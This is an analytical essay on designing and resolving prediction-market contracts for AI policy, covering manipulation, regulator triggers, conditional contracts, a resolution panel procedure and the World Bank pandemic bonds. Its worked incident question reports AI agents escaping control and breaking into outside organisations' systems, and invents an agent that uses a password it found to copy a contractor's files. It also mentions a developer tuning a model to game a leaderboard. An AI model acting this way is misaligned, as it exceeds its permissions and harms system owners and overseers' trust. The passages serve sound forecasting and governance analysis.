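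A rule change in August 2026 gives better evidence about what stops this manipulation. Polymarket began to settle these contracts on bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds instead of its price at one instant, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues identified 921 manipulator wallets in the 79 days before the change. Together, these wallets earned $3,168 per manipulated period before the change and $6 in a 79-day window after it. Surges against a 90-cent favourite succeeded 2.5% of the time, barely more than the 2.0% in normal periods.

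Polymarket's contract on the best AI model in June 2026 relied on a single reading of the Arena leaderboard at noon on the last day. Averaging the scores over two weeks would make a one-day lead count for only a fourteenth as much. Averaging worked for bitcoin because traders could not afford to hold the price up for long, but it would do nothing about a developer that submits a version tuned for Arena's voters and leaves it there.

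### When a regulator acts on the price

Few people gain from distorting the price of an AI contract today, because no regulator has to act on it. Suppose a regulator promised to inspect AI laboratories as soon as a Yes contract on a serious incident reached 30 cents, and that inspections would cut the chance of an incident from 40% to 5%.

If the price is 30 cents or more, the regulator inspects, the chance falls to 5%, and the contract is worth 5 cents. If the price is below 30 cents, the regulator does nothing and the contract is worth 40 cents. No price matches what the contract is worth after the regulator's response. This happens whenever the chance is at or above the trigger without action and below it with action.

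In practice the price would probably hover around 30 cents while traders guessed whether the regulator would keep its promise. If they expect it to act with probability a, the contract is worth 0.40 − 0.35a, which equals 0.30 when a is about 29%. The same price fits much greater dangers:

| Chance of an incident without inspections | Price | Chance of inspections that traders must expect |
|---|---|---|
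| 20% | 20 cents | 0% |
| 40% | 30 cents | 29% |
| 60% | 30 cents | 55% |
| 90% | 30 cents | 71% |

Once the danger passes the trigger, the price no longer shows how large it is.

In *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analysed what happens when decision-makers use market prices to decide whether to intervene. One of their examples is a supervisor who watches a bank's share price. The price adjusts to the expected intervention and so reveals less about the bank. A middling price could mean that the bank is fairly sound, or that it is failing and traders expect the supervisor to fix it. They found that the supervisor's own information and the market's work best together, because a supervisor who already knows roughly how the bank is doing can tell which case the price reflects. Similarly, a price of 5 cents on an AI incident could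 mean that the laboratories are safe or that traders are counting on inspections. A regulator would need its own information, such as reports from the laboratories, to tell which.

A fixed trigger also gives companies a reason to manipulate the price. A company that wants to avoid inspections could sell Yes shares to hold the price at 29 cents. Since the regulator would then do nothing, each share would be worth 40 cents on average, and the company would lose 11 cents per share. Selling a million shares would cost it about $110,000, a small sum if inspections would delay a major product. Other traders could earn those 11 cents by buying, so economists often expect manipulation to correct itself, but the traders would need enough money to keep buying for as long as the company kept selling.

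Many AI contracts have very little money available for trading. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Flash model added to the Arena Leaderboard* shows one with $828, and Orrery warns that prices at that level are unreliable.

Another trader might profit from setting off the trigger, as in the bitcoin example but with a regulator in place of the settlement rule. A trader who has quietly bought 100,000 No shares at 71 cents could buy 10,000 Yes shares to raise the Yes price from 29 cents to 30. The regulator then inspects, the No shares rise to about 95 cents, and the trader gains $24,000 on them while losing about $2,500 on the Yes shares.

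### Contracts that are void if the regulator acts

A conditional contract avoids the contradiction by covering only the case in which the regulator does nothing. It pays $1 if an incident occurs without inspections. If the regulator inspects, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money. As with Kalshi's last-price rule, the price depends only on what happens if the contract resolves normally. If traders see a 40% chance of an incident without inspections, the price should be 40 cents however likely inspections are, and the regulator can act on it without making it wrong.

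The contract works only while traders think the regulator might not act. If the regulator acts with probability a, a trader who spots a ten-cent error expects to gain 10(1 − a) cents by correcting it. When a is 95%, the expected gain is half a cent, which may not cover the cost of locking up the money. The price is therefore likely to be least reliable when the danger is so obvious that everybody expects inspections.

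A second contract, which is void unless the regulator acts, should trade at 5 cents, and the 35-cent gap between the two prices estimates the effect of inspections. Hanson's futarchy applies the same method to all of government. Voters choose a measure of national welfare, traders price that measure with and without each proposed policy, and the government adopts a policy if the measure's price is higher with it.

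The main objection is that a conditional price is not an estimate of cause and effect. Each price is the chance of an incident given what the regulator did, and the regulator's choice may itself be evidence of danger. Imagine that half of all laboratories have weak safeguards and half have sound ones, and that traders can't tell which:

| | Weak safeguards | Sound safeguards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
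| Chance of an incident without inspections | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of an incident with inspections | 8% | 2% | 5% |

The regulator has seen confidential reports, so it inspects 90% of the weak laboratories and 10% of the sound ones. Most of the laboratories it doesn't inspect are sound, so the contract without inspections trades at 16 cents instead of 40. The contract with inspections trades at 7.4 cents. Inspections cut the risk by 35 percentage points on average, but the difference between the prices is only about nine cents. If inspections were less effective and lowered the risk only to 50% at weak laboratories and 7% at sound ones, the contracts would trade at 16 cents without inspections and 46 cents with them. Inspections would then appear to raise the risk even though they lowered it.

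Hanson responds that the bias disappears if traders know what the decision-maker knows, which is one reason he wants insiders to trade. A regulator could also remove the bias by publishing its evidence before trading closes, but California's and New York's laws keep incident reports confidential.

Another reply is to let the price alone decide, which removes the influence of the regulator's private information. But other traders' information still affects how much a trader should bid. Under a 30-cent trigger, the contract without inspections counts only if its price stays below 30 cents, which tends to happen when other traders have good news about the laboratory. A trader whose own estimate is 40% should therefore bid less than 40 cents.

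The cleanest solution is to decide some cases by lottery. If contracts count only in those cases, the decision reveals nothing about the danger, and the prices under each possible decision can be compared like the two groups in a medical trial. A regulator could use a lottery to choose which laboratories get an extra audit, but it could hardly let a lottery decide whether to inspect a laboratory it believed dangerous. A lottery also weakens traders' incentives, because if it decides one case in 20, their bets count only a twentieth of the time.

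### Which defences work

**Position limits** reduce what anyone can gain by causing an event or tampering with a source. Dai and colleagues list them among the remedies for the bitcoin push. They also limit how many shares a company can sell to hold down a price. They work only if the exchange knows who owns each account. Kalshi verifies its users' identities, but on Polymarket's international exchange one person can open 13 wallets. The limits also apply to honest traders who want to correct a wrong price, so very low limits make an exchange's forecasts worse.

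Bans on staff trading deter employees who have a career to lose, and the OpenAI and Google cases show that companies and prosecutors are willing to act. A ban for AI contracts should cover the evaluators, the regulator's staff and the resolver as well as the developer, since all of them may know the answer early. Such a ban can't stop an employee from tipping off a friend, and it doesn't stop a company from timing its disclosures for reasons unrelated to the market.

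Averaging over time protects the price that officials read as well as the price that settles a contract. If other traders buy 5,000 shares a day, a company that sells to hold the price 11 cents too low loses $550 a day. If the regulator checks the price only once, the company may need to do this for just one day. If the regulator uses a 30-day average, the company has to keep selling for most of the month, losing up to $16,500, and other traders have time to notice and raise more money. However, an average responds more slowly to news, which matters if the price is supposed to warn of something imminent.

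Using several sources helps only if they are independent. Chainlink calculated the bitcoin price from many exchanges, but moving the price on the largest one was enough to move Chainlink's price, because traders who profit from price differences between exchanges quickly moved the price on the others. Ten newspapers that quote the same company statement are also one source. In the escaped-agent case, Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did. A rule that accepts either a victim's report or the developer's disclosure would have let a contract on such an attack resolve Yes even if OpenAI had said nothing.

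## A resolution procedure for forecasts used in AI policy

Six kinds of resolver can settle questions about AI. In this comparison, the speeds for exchange staff and token votes come from their records, and most other entries are judgments based on each resolver's past performance.

| Resolver | Speed | Cost | Who answers for a mistake | Main conflict of interest | Capability questions | Incident questions |
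|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange staff | Hours | Low | The exchange, to its regulator | Corrections cost the exchange money | Good if the rules name a ranking | Weak, because staff see only public evidence |
| Token vote | Two hours unchallenged, several days with a vote | $750 bonds | Nobody by name | Voters can bet on the contract | Fair for published scores | Poor |
| Random jury | Slower with each appeal | Fees that grow with each appeal | Nobody by name | Jurors earn more by matching the majority | Depends on who joins | Poor |
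| Language model | Minutes | Cents | Whoever chose the model and prompt | Its developer may be the subject | Good for published scores | Poor if little is public |
| Expert panel | Days to weeks | Thousands of dollars per case | Named members | Jobs, shares and past predictions | Good | Good with access to records |
| Public body | Months or longer | Public budget | The government and the courts | The answer may embarrass it or justify its policy | Good if it runs tests | Best access, but secrecy rules apply |

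According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, its staff take from one hour to more than twelve hours to determine an answer, usually because they are waiting for the source. A procedure for AI policy can use cheap resolvers for clear cases and pay experts for hard ones. It needs nine parts, some supported by much better evidence than others.

### Before anyone trades

Reviewing a question's wording before launch has the best statistical support, since Mahrous and Di Pietro linked hard-to-read rules to disputes. An office that runs 50 AI questions a year can review all of them. Bosse and colleagues give their question-writing agents a useful checklist: define every relevant term, and make sure a source will exist on the closing date. They advise against a question on AI investment "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar", because such a report may not appear.

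Reviewers should also try the wording on invented cases. Two people who have not spoken to the question's writer each rule on 20 invented events, and the writer revises the wording wherever they disagree. This takes little effort, but the method is untested. Perfect agreement isn't conclusive, because reviewers who would disagree on one case in seven still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20.

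The rules should name a source and a fallback. Among Polymarket contracts on the same topic and from the same quarter, those with an identifiable source had 27% lower odds of a dispute (95% interval 6% to 43%). InGame reports that CFTC staff now expect exchanges to name their data sources and assess how reliable, objective and resistant to manipulation those sources are.

The case for naming a fallback source in advance rests on individual failures. Kalshi's rulebook lets the exchange choose a new source after trading has begun, so traders can't know beforehand what it will be. Kalshi cited a government shutdown when it rewrote the rules of listed election contracts in October 2025. The operator should also save a copy of the source on the day of the ruling. Nechepurenko counted 194,124 web addresses in Polymarket's rules, but the record generally lacks the pages as they stood at the time.

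Clarifications need a dated log. Nechepurenko recommends storing the original rules, every update, when each update came relative to proposals and disputes, and a digital fingerprint of the source's content. The operator should also state whether an update applies to earlier trades. This is practical, since he could date 1,561 of Polymarket's 1,570 rule updates exactly. But a log would have recorded the note in the Strategy bitcoin case without preventing it. A stricter rule would let only the panel write clarifications, and only on points the original text leaves open. This rule is based on a few bad cases, and nobody has tested it.

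### From the deadline to a ruling

A program can resolve the clear cases, but the filter that selects them has to be strict. In Tarun Kota's thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, accuracy fell to 90.12% when the models resolved the safest three quarters of the questions. For AI policy, a program should resolve a question alone only if the source publishes a number or a plain yes or no, several models give the same answer, and nobody objects within 48 hours. Objecting should be free, because a thinly traded contract may have no holder with enough at stake to risk a bond. The operator should also send one in ten automatic rulings to the panel to measure the error rate. Wen and colleagues likewise recommend using language models to assist in disputes, not to replace existing systems.

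Everything else goes to five paid experts who may not trade on the question. Journalists have documented UMA voters betting on contracts they judged, but nobody has measured how much a trading ban would change the rulings. Kalshi's rulebook already bars its employees from trading on the exchange and a source agency's employees from trading contracts that depend on the agency. Kalshi also makes traders in sensitive markets disclose their employers, according to The Block's *Kalshi requires traders to disclose employers to curb insider trading* (2026). Panelists could disclose their employers too, along with any shares they hold in AI companies. A ruling should need four votes out of five, matching the 80% rule of the credit market's determinations committees.

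The panel should publish its vote and its reasons within two weeks. Metaculus administrators already explain some of their rulings, but no study has tested whether written reasons make rulings more accurate.

The losing side should get one appeal. Kalshi's review committee has 24 hours to decide and its ruling is final, but Kalshi's rulebook also lets traders take claims against each other to arbitration. For claims of $5,000 or more, the fee is $1,000, and three arbitrators with no interest in the matter give a written decision within 60 days of the hearing. An exchange could extend this arrangement to contested rulings.

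Appeals don't always improve accuracy. Suppose the panel is wrong 10% of the time, the losing side always appeals, and each of three reviewers independently judges a case correctly 80% of the time. If the reviewers decide the case again by majority vote, the final answer is wrong 10.4% of the time, slightly worse than the panel alone. If they must be unanimous to overturn the panel, the error rate falls to 5.6%. Further appeals would mostly keep traders' money locked up for longer.

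### Secret evidence and annulled questions

Giving the panel confidential access is the least proven part of the procedure. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that withheld material can change an expert's judgment, but METR was not deciding market payouts. Before trading opens, a developer could agree to show panelists the records of any incident that may fit the question. Trading would have to stop before the panel saw any of these records. The ruling would state what the panel requested, what it received and which dates the records covered.

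If the developer refuses to share its files, the panel should rule based on the other evidence and report the refusal. Annulling the question would let any company void a contract by withholding its files.

The rules also need to specify when a question will be annulled, before anyone has money at stake. For AI questions, the operator could annul the question and return every stake if neither answer gets four of the panel's five votes. If there is no proof by the evidence deadline, the question should resolve No, so that either answer is possible. This default will miss some hidden incidents, and readers of the forecast need to allow for them.

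### An incident question from draft to ruling

An official worried about AI agents escaping control might begin with "Will there be a serious AI incident in 2027?" The 2026 hacks could have resolved that question either way, depending on the definition. After review, the text might read:

> **Will an AI agent break into an outside organisation's computers in 2027?** This question resolves Yes if, between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC), an AI agent gains access to a computer system belonging to an organisation other than its developer or user, and nobody intended the agent to enter that system. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a computer. It gains access if it reads, changes or deletes non-public data, or runs code, without the system owner's permission. Scanning a system does not count, but entering a real system that the agent mistakes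 for a simulation does. The resolver accepts a written statement from the developer, the affected organisation or a government agency that establishes these facts. If statements conflict or leave a fact open, the panel decides, using public and confidential evidence that it receives by June 30, 2028. To rule Yes, it must find the facts at least 90% likely. If there is not enough evidence by June 30, 2028, the question resolves No. If neither answer gets four of the panel's five votes, the operator annuls the question and returns all stakes. Trading closes on December 31, 2027, or when the panel takes up a case, whichever is earlier.

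This wording would have counted the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. It excludes attacks in which a criminal uses an agent against a bank, because the criminal intended them.

A borderline case could still arise. Suppose an engineer asks a company's agent to tidy old files, and on November 18, 2027 the agent finds a password in an email and uses it to copy a folder from a contractor's server. The company discloses this on March 14, 2028, and argues that the access was permitted because the contractor had given the password to two of the company's engineers. The contractor replies that it gave permission only to those two people.

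The statements conflict, so the case goes to the panel, which votes four to one for Yes. The majority reasons that the owner never permitted an agent to enter. The dissenter thinks that software shares the permission of the engineer who runs it. A trader with a No position appeals, and two of the three reviewers agree with the dissenter, but the ruling stands because a reversal must be unanimous. Next year's question should state whether a person's permission extends to their agents.

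### A capability question from draft to ruling

A capability question can be precise about some details and still omit an important one. The Kalshi contract excluded from *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* specified the time to the minute but did not name a ranking.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revisit their assumptions when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects alone. A question about this might close without anybody having run a suitable test, so the operator would have to pay for one. Sarma and colleagues also report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and recommend test sets that evaluators keep under strict access controls. The text might read:

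The question "Will an AI system complete month-long software projects on its own in 2027?" resolves Yes if an AI system completes at least 10 of 20 projects in a test that starts in November 2027. Before trading opens, the operator hires an evaluator with no financial ties to an AI developer. The evaluator collects 30 finished, unpublished projects that each took skilled programmers at least 160 working hours, and writes a brief and hidden acceptance tests for each. Trading closes on September 30, 2027. The next day, the panel names five systems that any customer can buy, and each attempts the same ten pilot projects. The system that completes the most, or the cheapest if systems tie, takes the main test on the other 20. It gets one attempt at each project, with 14 days and $5,000 of computing, and nobody may help it after it starts. A project is complete if it passes every acceptance test.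 If an acceptance test is faulty, the evaluator corrects it and applies it to the same work. If the evaluator withdraws, the panel appoints another. If the main test is not finished by March 31, 2028, the operator annuls the question and returns all stakes.

The pilot round picks one system, which then has to succeed again on new projects. If all five systems took the main test instead, and the question resolved Yes if any of them passed, weak systems would have five chances to pass by luck. A system that can complete only 40% of such projects has a 24% chance of completing at least 10 of 20. With five such systems and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%.

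Suppose the system passes nine projects in the main test and fails another only because a hidden test looks for a file name that the brief never mentioned. The panel shows the brief and the test to two programmers who don't know the score. Both call the test faulty, the system's work passes the corrected version, and the panel rules Yes unanimously. The panel should mention in its reasons that 10 successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate from about 27% to 73%.

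The two invented cases would run on this timetable:

| Step | Incident question | Capability question |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | December 7, 2026 | January 11, 2027 |
| Reviewers rule on invented cases | December 14, 2026 | January 25, 2027 |
| Trading opens | December 21, 2026 | March 1, 2027 |
| Trading closes | December 31, 2027 | September 30, 2027 |
| Evidence arrives | March 14, 2028 | January 10, 2028 |
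| Panel publishes its ruling and reasons | March 28, 2028 | January 24, 2028 |
| Last day to appeal | April 4, 2028 | January 31, 2028 |
| Reviewers decide | April 18, 2028 | No appeal |
| Payment | April 19, 2028 | February 1, 2028 |

### Reporting the forecast

If the operator returns stakes after an annulment, the price is the chance of Yes given that the question gets an answer. Suppose the incident contract trades at 24 cents and forecasters separately put the chance of annulment at 10%. The report to the official should then show a 22% chance of Yes, a 68% chance of No and a 10% chance of no answer. It should also give the chance that the case will go to the panel, because a contested Yes is a weaker basis for action than an obvious one.

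Scored forecasters can estimate both chances by answering companion questions, though they will have little history to use at first because annulment rates differ so much between platforms. All these forecasts are about what the resolver will do, so the official still has to correct for missed events (m) and false positives (f) to get the chance of the event itself.

Several differently worded questions are safer than one, because an official who saw only one forecast would underestimate how much it depends on the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Different framings of the same definition can shift the estimates by another 10 to 15 years.

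The operator could list three versions of the incident question. One would require a government agency to confirm the break-in, another would accept the developer's or victim's word, and the third would rely on a panel with confidential access. If all three prices rise, the danger has probably grown, but if only the agency version rises, traders may just expect better reporting. Averaging the three prices would hide that difference.

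### From background reading to an automatic trigger

Forecasts that carry more weight should be resolved to a higher standard. For background reading, careful wording, a named source and a log of clarifications are probably enough, because the reader can compare the forecast with other evidence. Early warnings also need fast rulings, so the panel should issue a provisional one within about two days and correct it later if necessary. When forecasts are used to compare policies, the panel needs equally good access to evidence under each policy. Otherwise, a reporting law can look harmful because it reveals more incidents.

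An automatic trigger needs all nine parts. It should depend on a ruling or a direct measurement instead of a market price, because traders who expect the government to intervene will price in the effect of its response. Even then, the first step should be quick and reversible, such as an inspection within ten days.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank has tried a mechanical trigger for emergency funding. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, and in 2017 it bought $425 million of insurance for the poorest countries. Part of this came from bonds, whose buyers earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met set criteria.

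The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the criteria a coronavirus outbreak had to meet. At least 12 weeks had to pass from its start. The outbreak needed at least 250 cases, 250 deaths in the Bank's borrowing countries, and 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Confirmed cases had to exceed 20% of the total, and cases in borrowing countries had to be growing exponentially. An independent firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculations using World Health Organization (WHO) data.

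The outbreak officially began on December 31, 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on March 24, 2020. A calculation in April showed that growth was too slow to meet the growth condition, which was first met for the two weeks that began on March 31. AIR's report came out in mid-April, about 15 weeks after the start of the outbreak and five weeks after the WHO called it a pandemic. On April 27 the facility allocated the maximum payout, $195.84 million, to 64 countries, which had received all of the money by September 30.

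The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) called the facility slow and late. The World Bank says that when the trigger was met, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world's total. But Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, notes that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe crisis had been clear much earlier. Meenan also says that a slightly different path of reported cases might have prevented any payout.

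A long list of conditions makes such misses likely. Meenan counts seven, and if each had an independent 5% chance of failing to register in a real emergency, the trigger would miss about 30% of emergencies (1 − 0.95⁷).

The formula also needed interpretation during the crisis. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond?* corrected its account of the rules on March 5, and the next day reported the World Bank's clarifications of the start date and of which countries had to be affected. Investors had expected the payout. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank’s pandemic* reports that the riskier bonds traded for cents on the dollar in March, though bondholders still disagreed about the outcome just before AIR's April calculation.

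The facility also had a smaller "cash window" that a committee could spend at its discretion. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) explains that it was for outbreaks that didn't meet the strict criteria. The bonds paid nothing for Ebola, but the cash window paid $61.4 million towards two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, and the money moved within days of approval. For AI, a regulator could copy this split by letting a panel order quick, limited measures while expensive ones wait until the full criteria are met.

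The World Bank did not renew the insurance after it expired in July 2020. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* attributes the delay to the complex criteria but supports the general idea, citing successful earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru. Instruments measure an earthquake within minutes, whereas measuring an epidemic's growth depends on what countries test and report. AI incidents are more like epidemics in this respect, which is a reason to keep people involved in deciding whether the trigger has been met.

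### Objections to the procedure

If experts charge $200 an hour, two reviewers working a day each would cost $3,200 per question. A five-person panel that spends ten hours each on a case would cost $10,000, and three appeal reviewers working a day each would cost $4,800. If one question in four needs both the panel and the appeal, the average is about $6,900 per question, or $345,000 a year for 50 questions. A government could afford that, but it is too much for most questions on a commercial exchange. The capability test would cost more, with up to $350,000 for computing alone if all five systems use their full budgets in the pilot and the winner does so again in the main test.

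The procedure can be slow. The incident question can stay open for six months after the year ends, and traders' money stays locked up until it is resolved. An official doesn't have to wait for the final ruling, because a disclosed break-in is grounds for action. The delay matters more for a trigger that depends on the ruling, so that trigger should start with a provisional ruling.

Most AI contracts attract few traders and little money, and a better resolution procedure won't change that by itself. A government could subsidise trading, but that would also make manipulation more profitable. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that AI forecasters can cover many questions that markets don't, including some without clear resolution criteria. But officials can check these forecasters' record only on questions that somebody has resolved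 properly.

A regulator that funds the panel might want a ruling that supports its policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The panel could publish its votes, and its members could serve fixed terms and be protected from removal by the regulator. Private money creates pressure too. Goodell Ugalde's *How Markets Price Reality* describes how the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian learned that his short report on a missile strike had become central to settling a Polymarket wager of more than $23 million. Questions that depend on one reporter or one panelist should therefore have small position limits or no betting at all.

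**Scored forecasters may do as well as markets.** Goodell Ugalde recommends public investment in forecasting without speculation, which is probably the better choice for AI incidents. Scored forecasters don't lock up money, gain little from hiding an incident and can accept an annulment without anyone losing a stake. Kota cites a review of 160 publications that favoured prediction markets over other methods, but that advantage may not hold for a thinly traded AI contract. A market makes more sense for a capability question like the software test, where many people may know something useful and the operator controls the evidence. An office could run both on the same questions for a few years, resolve them with the same panel and compare the scores.
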